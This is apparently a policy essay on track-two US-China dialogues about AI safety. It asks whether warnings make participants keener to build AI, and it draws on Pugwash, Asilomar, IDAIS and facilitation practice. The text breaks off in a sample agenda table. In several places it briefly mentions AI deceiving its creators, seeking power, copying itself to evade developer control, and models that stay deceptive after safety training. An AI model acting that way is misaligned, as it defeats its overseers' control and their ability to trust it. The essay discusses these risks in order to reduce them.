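Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project when the threat of a German bomb had gone, later helped found the best-known of these series, the Pugwash conferences. According to New America's *To Achieve Global AI Cooperation We Need Multidisciplinary Dialogues*, the first conference brought together 22 scientists from ten countries in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash in 1957. Scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain kept meeting to discuss nuclear arms control for the rest of the Cold War.

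The organisers believed that scientists could put national loyalties aside and work on a shared problem. Guest and colleagues, drawing on the historians Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse, report that participants never quite managed this, but that the belief helped keep up goodwill when relations between their governments were bad. The Soviet scientists had closer ties to their government than the Americans did. This probably made them less candid, but also gave them a better chance of passing on what they heard.

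Guest and colleagues cite another historian, Paul Rubinson, for the view that Pugwash contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. In the 1960s American scientists at Pugwash argued that missile defences would worsen the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Their Soviet colleagues at first found this strange, since a defence seemed harmless. If the scientists helped persuade the Soviet government, then discussing the danger made it less interested in building missile defences. But the American government made the same argument to Soviet leaders directly, and missile defences were expensive and unreliable, so the 1972 treaty might have come about without Pugwash.

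The arms race continued during the Pugwash conferences. The Soviet Union had fewer than a thousand nuclear warheads when the conferences began and about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The conferences probably did not cause this growth, because both superpowers were already building weapons quickly before the scientists first met.

The clearest harm that Guest and colleagues describe is to reputations. The Pugwash conferences lost credibility in the United States because much of their early money came from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom many Americans considered too friendly to communism. Other people ignored Pugwash because they thought it was too anti-communist. Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance because it feared that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. Several people associated with the conferences lost influence. A safety dialogue can therefore backfire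 by discrediting the people who urge caution and leaving decisions to everyone else, even if it doesn't make anyone enthusiastic about a technology.

Pugwash is a poor test of capabilities enthusiasm because its participants already knew that nuclear weapons were powerful. Both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs by 1957. The worry with AI is mainly about listeners who haven't yet realised how powerful it might become. Governments also controlled nuclear weapons, which had no commercial market, whereas AI is largely an invention of private companies, as R. David Edelman points out in his Brookings interview. Chinese scientists took little part in Pugwash, so it offers limited guidance on how a dialogue with them might go.

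### Asilomar

In 1973 biologists worked out how to move genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. The next year some of them publicly asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments, because they feared someone might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether and how to resume the experiments.

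The participants spent part of the meeting on technical precautions, such as altering bacteria so they could not survive outside a laboratory. Paul Berg, the main organiser, thought these discussions interested the scientists most and kept them engaged with the rest of the meeting. The participants recommended safety guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies in other countries adopted. Guest and colleagues call the conference a good example of an event that reduced the risks of a new technology.

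The field then grew very fast. Investors and scientists founded Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, in 1976. Within two years its researchers had helped make human insulin in bacteria, and patients could buy it by the end of 1982. Berg had invited journalists to Asilomar so that nobody could dismiss it as secretive, and the journalists told a wide audience that biologists could now rewrite genes. This publicity looks like a possible attention hazard.

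The dates count against that explanation. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, three months before the conference, so some people had already seen its commercial value. By 1974 the Soviet government had also set up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that tried to use the new genetics to make biological weapons. The five participants from Soviet institutions at Asilomar could not have prompted that programme, because it already existed.

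The guidelines are a more plausible link between the conference and the growth. They allowed most of the postponed experiments to go ahead under agreed precautions, and laboratories that followed the guidelines could tell the public and their funders that the work was safe. A safety agreement can therefore speed up a technology without making anyone more enthusiastic about it, because it gives permission to people who already wanted to build it. The same could happen with AI if governments agreed on a safety standard that companies could easily meet.

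Asilomar also had much easier politics than a US-China dialogue. By Guest and colleagues' count, 86 of the participants came from American institutions and 53 from elsewhere, but only 12 came from countries that were not American allies: six from Switzerland, five from the Soviet Union and one from Poland. Most of the biologists depended on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the guidelines by withholding money, whereas AI companies raise their own. A biologist who waited a few months risked little more than losing credit for a discovery, while some AI executives think that whoever finishes first will gain a lasting advantage.

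### The Brookings-Tsinghua talks

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, with private funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the organisers' account of the first five years, was published shortly before the official talks of May 2024. Teams of security and technology experts met quietly in neutral countries, and held their ninth meeting in Munich in February 2024. They wanted to understand how each country decides to use AI in military systems, and to find out whether they could agree on limits.

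By then, according to the organisers, the two teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under human oversight, and that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They had also started a glossary, because they often meant different things by the same words. For the first six terms, which included "autonomy" and "lethality", they set out and compared the definitions their governments had already published, rather than negotiating common ones.

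Nine months after the Munich meeting, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed almost the same principle about nuclear weapons. The experts may have helped by showing each government that the other could accept it. But others had also recommended such a promise, and neither president has said where the idea came from.

Edelman and his Brookings colleague Ryan Hass described the dialogue again in Geneva in the summer of 2026. Edelman said the two sides have kept it going out of shared interest, without much trust in each other. Both countries worry that terrorists or criminals could use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that an accident with military AI could lead to a war neither wants. Hass said that sudden advances sometimes follow meetings that seem to achieve nothing. Edelman was struck to hear from Beijing that the technology was moving too fast for the Chinese government to keep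 up, because he was used to hearing Americans say this about their own government.

Neither man describes participants becoming keener on an AI race, and Edelman calls the idea of an arms race unhelpful. This is mildly reassuring, because they have watched the same dialogue for seven years. But they were answering a question about people who are cynical about track two, so they had little reason to mention its side effects. Their participants also specialise in military technology and presumably already thought AI was important.

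In 2024 the organisers appealed for urgency by writing that China and the United States were leading the world in military AI and that the United States had "a notable lead". They wanted the pace of progress to push governments into reducing the risks. But the same facts could just as easily have given readers in Beijing a reason to catch up and readers in Washington a reason to protect the lead.

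### Role-play in Thailand

Participants in another series of US-China talks on military AI met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, took part. He and an anonymous former senior American official described the series in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*.

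According to the former official, the Chinese participants at first preferred to discuss broad principles. The group therefore acted out an incident between two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, in which an algorithm's mistake causes one side's weapon to hit the other's plane and kill the pilot. The players found that in a tense situation nobody would believe it was an accident unless the side responsible had already done a great deal of work on safety and openness. The official said this was an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who saw that principles would not be enough. The group then drafted guidelines for testing military AI and investigating accidents. An article in China-US Focus also describes simulations as an especially valuable part of past expert exchanges.

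In these accounts, this is the best example of a discussion of danger that seems to have made people more careful. The exercise was about an accident that would hurt both sides, and the players could not have solved their problem by building better AI than the other country. However, the evidence is one American's opinion of what Chinese colleagues learned.

A discussion of acceptable error rates went less well. A Chinese official proposed a 75% safety level. When the Americans asked if a 25% risk of an accident was really acceptable, he asked how much harm an accident would do, and suggested one dead American. The former official thought the Chinese official may have been joking.

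One participant was fairly confident that Biden and Xi would not have put AI on the agenda of their November 2023 summit without track-two talks. Officials needed to become comfortable with such a complicated subject before they could recommend it to their leaders. That is plausible, though ChatGPT had been out for a year by then, and Britain had just held an AI safety summit that China attended.

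The former official also assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information about the Americans, and didn't mind, because an intelligence report would get their message to Beijing faster. But an intelligence officer may be more interested in the Americans' progress on AI than in their arguments about safety. The group's next subject was how generative AI might help someone design chemical or biological weapons, and a summary of that discussion could easily include the capability but omit the warnings. If that happened, the people who became enthusiastic would be readers in Beijing or Washington who had never attended the dialogue.

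### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are closest to the meetings that Guest and colleagues had in mind, because senior computer scientists lead them and they focus on catastrophic risk. After the first dialogue, near Oxford in October 2023, the scientists included the danger of a race in their warning. They called on governments to prevent the worst outcomes from malicious or careless actors and "to rein in reckless competition" (statement reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*).

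In Beijing in March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed on red lines, which are things developers should never build AI to do. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, these included AI copying or improving itself without human involvement, seeking power and deceiving its creators. In Venice that September, participants asked states to support AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and fund research on verifying safety claims (AGORA, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)*, 2024). Participants met in Shanghai in July 2025 for a fourth dialogue, on misaligned AI (IDAIS, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*).

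*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the conveners, as saying after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference when making policy. He is well placed to know about China, but he was praising his own project and didn't name any policy.

Only some of the dates fit his claim. Five months after the scientists in Venice asked states to support safety institutes, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. But Britain and the United States had set up theirs more than a year earlier, and China had an obvious reason to want one too. The case for the red lines is weaker, because China's premier, Li Qiang, had already talked about red lines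 for AI at Davos in January 2024, two months before the scientists met in Beijing, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by the Beijing-based AI safety consultancy Concordia AI.

The same survey allows a rough check for the opposite effect. Chinese researchers published an average of 6 papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI in the seven months up to October 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the next six. Local governments were also promoting AGI or large models, but Beijing's city government had issued its policy in May 2023, before the first dialogue. Three more local governments followed after October, with policies that mainly promoted development but included some safety measures. So interest in both safety and capabilities was rising in China during the early dialogues, which doesn't match capabilities enthusiasm as Guest and colleagues describe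 it. A few dozen scientists are unlikely to have caused much of either increase so quickly.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had pushed AI harder as a source of economic growth since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and had also begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. R1's success is a better explanation for the push than anything said at a dialogue.

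The scientists who sign these statements are also less likely than some other participants to respond to warnings by wanting to build AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were publicly worried about AI before the first meeting and already knew it could be powerful. A better test is how some of the other participants reacted. Chinese company representatives attended the Beijing meeting, and former heads of state joined the second half of the Venice meeting, after the scientists had drafted their statement. A former president who hears from Turing Award winners that AI could escape human control is much like the official at the briefing in the opening example. The public statements don't reveal what the former leaders told their successors.

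### The wider set of dialogues

In May 2024 Concordia AI counted eight track 1.5 or track-two dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two focused on the safety of the most advanced AI. The participants were mainly experts on foreign policy and the military, with fewer scientists and company representatives. Jay Kimmel cites a more recent count of 12, which suggests that such talks have become more common, though the dialogues may have been counted differently.

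AI also comes up in talks about trade and technology. In October 2025, former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry met in Beijing for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy and discussed semiconductors, among other subjects, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). People who spend their careers on military balances or chip supplies are used to asking which country is ahead, so they may hear a warning about AI accidents as news about that contest.

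Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in track-two talks or AI safety to rate 12 possible subjects for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every subject and thought the subjects were more urgent.

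Kimmel asked thirteen people, most of whom he knew personally, so his sample is not representative. He also asked about the prospects for talks, not about building AI. Still, the result is a reason to treat participants' own accounts with care. People who keep going to dialogues probably believe in them more than the officials they hope to influence do.

### What the two sides want to discuss

American and Chinese participants often arrive with different worries. A Chinese participant in several expert discussions wrote in Geopolitechs, after the official talks of May 2024, that the Americans mostly wanted to know whether China took the existential risks of advanced AI seriously and would adopt similar standards. By existential risks he meant the use of AI to control or make weapons of mass destruction. Most of the Chinese experts were more concerned about their country's right to develop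 AI and how far American export controls and sanctions would go. Some thought China already regulated AI more strictly than the United States, which relied on companies' voluntary promises.

A Chinese listener in such a meeting may hear an American's warning about catastrophe as an argument for keeping chips from China. The listener could reject the warning as a tactic, or conclude that the Americans must think AI is extremely valuable if they go to such lengths to keep it from others, and that China needs its own chips and models. The second response would be capabilities enthusiasm, but export controls would have contributed more to it than the warning. The Geopolitechs writer doesn't report that anyone responded this way. He thought it would take concrete research to prove that these risks exist.

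The concern persisted in 2026. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises what Chinese experts published around President Trump's visit in May. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to share information about accidents and methods of testing models, but wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange, but recognised that competing for a technological lead creates a security dilemma.

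In another of these essays, researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank, cited Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that managing AI risks had become a global problem, and concluded that China and the United States should lead an international effort to govern AI. The essay was published when both governments wanted the summit to go well, and the same researchers may give different advice in private. But it shows that at least some Chinese experts took the Mythos announcement as an argument for cooperation, which is a counterexample to the idea that a rival's warning makes people race.

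Xiao Qian, who leads the Tsinghua side of the dialogue with Brookings, thinks the main obstacles are political. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she asked both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and to stop treating every AI development as part of a rivalry. She considers misuse by terrorists and criminals the most promising subject for early cooperation. Visitors to Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026 similarly concluded that proposals about losing control of AI were unlikely to get far with Chinese regulators, while those about stopping bad actors had better prospects (Asia Society, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*).

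Anyone who wants a dialogue to discourage racing therefore faces a tradeoff, because misuse is easier to discuss than loss of control but gives governments less reason to hold back. It is still possible to raise loss of control, since in his speech at the same conference Xi himself called for AI that is always under human control.

### Race language from outside

Governments' public statements can also change what participants are able to say in a dialogue. When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, scientists were in Shanghai for the fourth International Dialogue on AI Safety, and the World AI Conference opened there three days later. Samm Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one of the meetings in the city had complained that the plan's race language had hurt advocates of guardrails in China.

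The participant complained that after a government announced it was racing, people who already wanted caution found it harder to persuade their colleagues. This reverses the order of events that Guest and colleagues worry about, in which people hear about AI's power at a dialogue and take their enthusiasm home. Banning talk of competition from the meeting would not have helped those who wanted caution. This is a single remark, but the participant was describing their own side's debate, which outsiders can rarely observe. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI similarly told Transformer that the race story "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

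American advocates of caution have a similar problem. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of a Meta-funded lobbying group said American lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. The Pugwash scientists faced similar suspicion. Xiao writes that researchers now need to be able to attend technical discussions without fearing that doing so will make travel harder or damage their employers' reputations.

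If these drawbacks deter cautious people, those who attend may be more competitive than those who don't. An observer could then mistake a change in who attends for a change in what attendees think.

### Why both success and harm are hard to see

The confidentiality and deniability that make track-two dialogues useful also make them hard to evaluate. A minister who tightens a safety rule after talking to a participant has no reason to credit the dialogue, and one who orders more chips instead has even less reason to mention it.

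Joint statements are especially poor evidence of whether a dialogue did harm. They contain only what everyone present was willing to sign, so they would never include a participant's private wish to get ahead or a disagreement about whether the risk was real. They are better evidence of success, because Chinese and American scientists who sign the same red lines have at least taken a public position that their colleagues can hold them to.

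Organisers also choose whom to invite, and usually prefer people who will engage constructively. They write most of the public accounts, which funders and future participants read. This doesn't make the accounts false. Participants have doubts too. In *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?*, a May 2026 podcast from Tsinghua CISS, Xiao and three Chinese guests discussed whether track two was "merely talking". Their concern was that dialogues might achieve nothing, but someone who checks only whether a dialogue succeeded will not notice an unwanted effect.

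Interviews with a handful of enthusiastic regulars are also likely to miss a small number of participants who leave wanting to speed up AI development. If 12 dialogues each involved 30 people, and one participant in 50 left with both the wish and the means to do so, that would be about seven people. They would matter a great deal if one of them ran a large laboratory.

An outside researcher could learn more by questioning participants confidentially before a dialogue and again several months later. As with the simulation games, the researcher would also need a comparison group. Visa problems kept some scientists from attending Pugwash, and if they also keep people from attending AI dialogues, those people could be the comparison group. The comparison would be imperfect because governments are more likely to refuse visas to people who work on sensitive technology, and those people may already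 be keener on building AI.

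## Agenda, participants and facilitation: practices meant to limit the effect

Organisers have to decide how to run safety dialogues without knowing how often such meetings make people keener to build AI. Guest and colleagues give the fullest advice, and Guest and Williams list topics that are unlikely to leak sensitive information. Nobody seems to have tested this advice by comparing dialogues that follow it with dialogues that don't. The advice rests mostly on handbooks, a few precedents and the authors' own judgement.

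### Keeping the discussion on safety

Guest and colleagues ask facilitators to keep participants focused on safety, because a listener may accept that AI will be powerful without taking in the danger. This advice is their own judgement.

Organisers can do much to limit the effect when they plan the agenda. If a meeting opens with an hour-long demonstration of the newest models, participants see how powerful AI is before they hear about any risk. It could open instead with a discussion of one specific accident and how to prevent it. Guest and colleagues also suggest discussing particular safety measures, such as licences for training the most capable models, safety tests before release, and registers of who owns large numbers of AI chips. In a 2023 survey they cite, 98% of 51 experts agreed that AGI companies should assess the risks of powerful models before deploying them. The experts all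 seem to have been from the West, so participants in a dialogue could find out whether Chinese experts agree.

The drawback of a strict focus on safety is that many participants care about other things and may not attend if they hear that their main concern is off topic. Chinese experts have often wanted to talk about their country's right to develop AI, and governments at the UN meeting in Geneva put capacity-building first. Organisers could give AI's benefits a session on the second day and ask what precautions each use would need.

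### Military uses of AI

Guest and colleagues also suggest spending little time on military uses of AI, such as cyberattacks or finding submarines. People often think of national security as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas an accident might hurt everyone. The advice is meant to prevent race dynamics, and it too is mainly their judgement.

Dialogues about military AI are a useful test of a general rule against military topics. The Brookings-Tsinghua talks have dealt with the subject since 2019, and their organisers don't describe anyone becoming keener on a race. In Thailand, a role-play about a fatal mistake by a military algorithm seems to have made participants more careful. These accounts come from people who believe in the talks, so they might not mention harm. Still, they don't support such a rule. Neither does Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, in which warnings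 about accidents with military AI did not make Americans want more of it.

What participants discuss about military AI probably matters more than whether they discuss it. If they talk about how AI could help a navy find submarines, each side will think about what it could gain or lose, whereas deciding what to do when an AI system wrongly reports a submarine is a problem they share.

The advice makes more sense for the meetings that Guest and colleagues mainly had in mind, where most participants are computer scientists who came to discuss misaligned AI. A session on weapons might draw their attention to uses of AI they had ignored, whereas military specialists already know about these uses.

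Avoiding military AI altogether would also rule out some of the most promising subjects. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), written before the official talks that autumn, called the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China. A dialogue that banned military topics could not have helped prepare that statement.

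Asia Society considers cyberattacks an especially sensitive topic because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure and American fears about stolen technology. It thinks the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons may be an easier topic to start with, since neither government wants these capabilities to spread.

It also describes a way to share a safeguard without the dangerous details. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting. They have also worked with Anthropic to develop software to detect dangerous nuclear content, and other AI companies are learning the method through an industry group. This precedent among American institutions doesn't show that rivals could do the same.

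### Explaining loss of control directly

In *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* (2023), Mikhail Samin says that people who lobby governments should explain to them why they might lose control of AI, instead of presenting AI as a powerful threat. He expects the intelligence community to hear points about capabilities "ten times louder" than points about danger.

Samin says governments usually see AI as something like a gun that can kill but also produces money. A government that thinks this way will try to keep the gun away from criminals and have one itself. It has no reason to stop everyone from building such a valuable technology unless someone explains that the AI could turn on whoever builds it.

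He cites a campaign group whose web page predicted that criminals would probably use AI to hack everything and shut down the internet. He thought that cybersecurity experts would dismiss the story and that it might encourage people to invest in AI for cyberattacks. The group made some changes after he spoke to them. Before any campaign, he recommends a premortem, in which people imagine that the campaign has failed and work out why. Organisers of a dialogue could do the same with their agenda. It would take an hour or two and the help of someone who knows how a defence ministry would read the agenda.

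The earlier illustration of how a listener weighs power against danger partly supports Samin, because a warning about loss of control makes a government more worried about its own AI. But a listener there who only half accepted the danger became more eager to build AI, and one who fully accepted it could still race against a rival. Explaining loss of control therefore needs to come with some discussion of how both sides could hold back and check that the other was doing so.

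Commenters on the post thought Samin was too strict. One argued that campaigners could press for modest rules while also mentioning extinction. Another thought even imperfect rules would help establish that AI needs oversight. After talking to people who work on policy, Samin moved towards the commenters' view and thought it might be fine to raise other risks to get a meeting and then bring up extinction. In a later edit, he wrote that the post no longer fully represented his views.

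He also said people in Washington had confirmed that some of the mistakes he had worried about had already happened, but he did not say what they were. His argument is plausible, but his evidence is his own experience and second-hand anecdotes.

### Topics that reveal little

Guest and Williams try to limit capabilities diffusion and disclosure by looking for topics that people can discuss using public information. They also explain how each topic could still go wrong.

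| Topic | Why it is fairly safe | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' safety practices | People can compare audits without describing how a model works | If a company has started testing for a dangerous ability, others may infer that its models have it |
| National regulation | Laws and regulators are public | Participants may base their view of the most urgent risk on unreleased models |
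| Red lines and international institutions | The discussion is mostly about rules | Participants may use private experiments to argue for a rule |
| How an accident could happen | Published research has plenty of examples | A story from inside a company may reveal what its models can do |
| Detecting unusual behaviour in AI | The methods add little to what a model can do | Details may depend on how a particular system works |
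| Testing whether AI can evade human control | A rival would find such an ability hard to use as a weapon | The test methods may help people build more independent AI agents |

Guest and Williams would rather share tests of whether AI can evade its developers than tests of whether it can help make a weapon. Testers often try to bring out a dangerous ability with better prompts or more training, so someone who learns how to run a good bioweapons test may also learn how to get better help with a bioweapon. A rival has less use for an AI system that can evade its developers, for example by copying itself onto a server they don't control.

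Sheehan (2026) goes further in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He thinks methods of testing for dangerous abilities, including the ability to discover new pathogens, are among the most valuable things the two countries could share. He acknowledges that knowing how to test for an ability can be close to knowing how to build it, and wants exchanges to strongly favour safety. For example, he thinks Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. If the technical details are too risky to share, he suggests discussing general approaches to testing instead.

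That test is sensible in principle, but people can rarely estimate such percentages beforehand. For example, the researchers who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback would have struggled to predict how much it would later help ChatGPT.

Guest and colleagues recommend a clear rule against sharing technical details that could speed up AI development. They also recommend choosing participants who are likely to follow it and steering discussion towards concepts. But they recommend technical sessions too, because rivals can work together on technical questions, which often have right answers. A strict rule would make these sessions less useful. Organisers could limit them to published papers, such as one Guest and Williams cite in which language models trained to deceive kept doing so after standard safety training. Participants would then be unable to describe new problems in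 unreleased systems, which may be what the others most need to hear about.

Guest and colleagues doubted that dialogues would spread many technical insights, so a very strict rule may have little benefit. Governments, at least, have a stronger reason to prevent disclosure. According to Asia Society, a US executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of AI's hacking abilities, partly because publishing the thresholds could reveal information about cyber operations.

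Saying too little can also make a race worse. Sheehan argues that if leaders know nothing about a rival's safeguards, they will assume that it has abandoned safety to get ahead. Guest and Williams point out that security agencies also tend to assume the worst about a rival's capabilities, so a country may race to match capabilities its rival doesn't have. They suggest a debrief after the meeting, where participants might notice that they have a distorted idea of the other side's AI. This would work only if someone in the debrief knew enough to correct them. The mathematical models give conflicting results on whether accurate information would slow the race, so organisers can't assume that it would.

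### Whom to invite

Guest and colleagues think it is usually worth inviting people from other countries, even if the organisers mainly care about the United States and China. When everyone in the room is American or Chinese, it is easy to see the meeting as a contest between the two countries. A wider group may also protect participants from being accused of dealing with an enemy. This is again a judgement, and a wider group has drawbacks. A larger range of interests makes agreement harder, and many leading experts come from American allies. Of the ten countries producing the most AI research, India was the only one besides the United States and China that was not a clear American ally. If organisers add a Briton, a Canadian and a Japanese researcher, Chinese participants may feel outnumbered. People from neutral countries would make the group more balanced, but might know less about AI.

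Organisers should also invite people with different opinions of the rival country, including some who distrust it. Hawkish officials are more likely to take a dialogue seriously if it included someone they respect. But that person is also more likely to talk about winning the race. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend choosing people who will follow the meeting's rules and look beyond official positions, which is standard advice in track-two handbooks. If organisers apply this too strictly, they will invite only people who already agree with them.

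It is harder to decide whether to invite people who build AI. They may be drawn to its potential, and they know the most technical secrets. Guest and colleagues suggest considering a meeting without researchers who work on the most advanced capabilities, if those researchers would add little. But these researchers often know best how AI systems fail, and they can change what their companies do. Inviting companies' safety researchers might be a reasonable compromise, though they also work for companies in the race.

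Asia Society argues that government officials who know how to test advanced AI often lack authority, while those with authority can't evaluate it. The 2024 Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American president, and Asia Society thinks this was mainly because generalists ran them. A safety dialogue needs some people who understand the tests and some who can get a government or company to use them.

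If a dialogue meets more than once, organisers must also decide how many participants to replace. New participants bring new connections, while returning ones have had time to build trust. The psychologist Nadim Rouhana ran long-term workshops for influential Israelis and Palestinians with Herbert Kelman. In *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, Rouhana (2000) describes how, after going home, participants partly "unlearned" what they had understood about the other side, especially when relations were bad, and often had to learn it again at the next meeting. This is a practitioner's observation, but it is a good reason to keep most of the same people. A participant who left one AI dialogue worried about accidents may need reminding after months of news about who is ahead.

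### Solving a problem together

If the United States and China negotiated over AI safety, China might offer more safety testing in return for American chips. Each would then be treating safety as a favour to the other. Sheehan warns against this kind of bargaining. He wants each country to make its AI safer because it believes its own security depends on doing so, whatever the other does.

Track-two organisers have a method for avoiding negotiation. In the 1960s John Burton, an Australian former diplomat, brought together people from Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore to discuss a border dispute. According to CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021), he treated the conflict as a problem for the participants to understand and solve together. The facilitator helped them work out their own solutions instead of proposing any.

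Meetings of this kind became known as problem-solving workshops. Peter Jones, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, lists the conditions they try to create. Participants should be equals, even if their countries are not. They should feel that they share a purpose and need each other's help, and a facilitator should guide them using agreed rules.

These conditions have better experimental support than most of the other practices. Rouhana cites social psychology research that contact between hostile groups improves attitudes only under strict conditions, including equal status, common goals, dependence on each other and support from institutions on both sides. He warns that contact can also backfire, as critics claimed a workshop in Northern Ireland did. But this research is about how people see another group, and someone could come to like their Chinese colleagues and still want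 their own company to build AI first.

Guest and colleagues recommend establishing a common purpose by asking participants at the start what goals they share. For example, all of them might want to know quickly if an AI system anywhere had escaped its developers' control. The facilitator could then ask them to set aside broader disputes between their countries. Setting these disputes aside has a drawback, since they affect what the participants' governments will accept.

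The facilitator also needs the participants' trust. Guest and colleagues advise facilitators to ask open questions, repeat people's views back to check that they have understood them, and be honest about why they are there. A facilitator who wants governments to slow down AI should say so, because participants may lose trust if they find out later.

### When the talk turns to winning

*The Problem-Solving Workshop* (Kelman and Cohen, 1976) describes three ways a facilitator can intervene. A theoretical input introduces an idea or research finding, a content observation clarifies what people are saying, and a process observation points out how the discussion is going. Jones adopted these in his handbook, and Guest and colleagues adapted them for AI.

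Suppose an American participant says that the first country to build superintelligence will write the rules for everyone, so safety can wait until the race is over. A Chinese participant replies that his country can't risk coming second. Several people start comparing their countries' chips.

As a theoretical input, the facilitator could mention the finding that deceptive models stayed deceptive after safety training, then ask how the winning country would know that its AI was following its orders. This brings the danger back into a conversation that had been only about power. It works best if the facilitator knows the research well, since a participant who builds AI will notice a mistake.

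For a content observation, she might say, "I think you mean different things by winning. Is it selling the most AI, having the stronger army, or being the first to build superintelligence?" People who want to sell more AI may realize they don't need to race to superintelligence. The participants may also find that they do disagree, which is still useful to know.

As a process observation, she could point out that each side has said it must hurry because the other will never slow down, and that nobody has asked the other side whether this is true. Jones once broke a deadlock between two groups this way. Each group thought its own politics was messy and the other's was orderly, so each expected the other to act first. He pointed out that both believed the same thing.

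All three can backfire. A participant may feel that the facilitator has told him off in front of foreigners, or always interrupts participants from the same country. Facilitators might do better to make some of these remarks during a coffee break. There are no agreed standards for training facilitators, and most learn by assisting someone more experienced, according to Jones. Few are likely to know much about AI, so organisers may need to pay for two people, one who can run a difficult conversation and one who understands the technology.

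If a large group gets stuck, the facilitator can pass the question to a smaller working group. Guest and colleagues mention Jones's example of Indian and Pakistani submariners, whose shared experience might help them make progress when a larger group can't. Engineers who test AI models may have a similar bond. But people who understand each other's work are also more likely to exchange technical details, so someone should remind them of the rule before they start.

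### Confidentiality, money and readouts

Many dialogues use the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Guest and colleagues recommend it because people speak more freely when nobody can quote them by name. For example, a participant can admit doubts about their own country's AI programme without being named in the press.

But the rule protects only the speaker's identity. A participant can still go home and report that a rival's models have become much better at hacking, as long as they don't say who told them. Organisers who are worried about such disclosures therefore need a separate agreement about what people may repeat.

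Keeping some participants' names private may also help, particularly the names of people who could lose influence at home by attending. But an anonymous group has less authority. Guest and colleagues suggest naming only the participants for whom publicity is useful and telling the public that others attended.

Funding and location both affect participants' credibility. Guest and colleagues recommend funding from foundations with no strong ties to a political party or to a hard or soft line on another country, mainly because of what happened when Pugwash relied on Cyrus Eaton. Such funding may take longer to find. For the location, they suggest somewhere like Singapore or Switzerland. Both choices make it harder for critics to discredit participants who go home and argue for caution, but neither makes participants less excited about AI.

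A readout can reach many more people than the meeting did. Guest and colleagues hope that if experts from both countries publicly say they are worried, neither government will avoid safety measures because it thinks the other doesn't care. They also suggest including specific policies or research questions. But a short public summary risks keeping the most dramatic claim about AI's power and losing the rest. A defence ministry might be more interested in a sentence such as "AI could soon defeat any army" than in a page of recommendations. A premortem would also help here, because the drafters can ask someone who distrusts the rival country what they would do after reading the summary.

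### A two-day meeting of 20 people

Suppose a foundation pays for a two-day meeting near Geneva on the risk of losing control of AI. The 20 participants are six Americans, six Chinese, and two people each from Singapore, India, Brazil and Britain. Six work for AI companies, four of them on safety. The table compares a weak agenda with a revised one.

| Session | Weak agenda | Revised agenda |
|---|---|---|
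| Day 1, morning | AI companies demonstrate their newest models | Participants agree on accidents they all want to prevent, then trace how one could happen using published research |
| Day 1, afternoon | A panel discusses AI and the military balance | Small groups discuss how outside auditors could test whether a model can evade human control |
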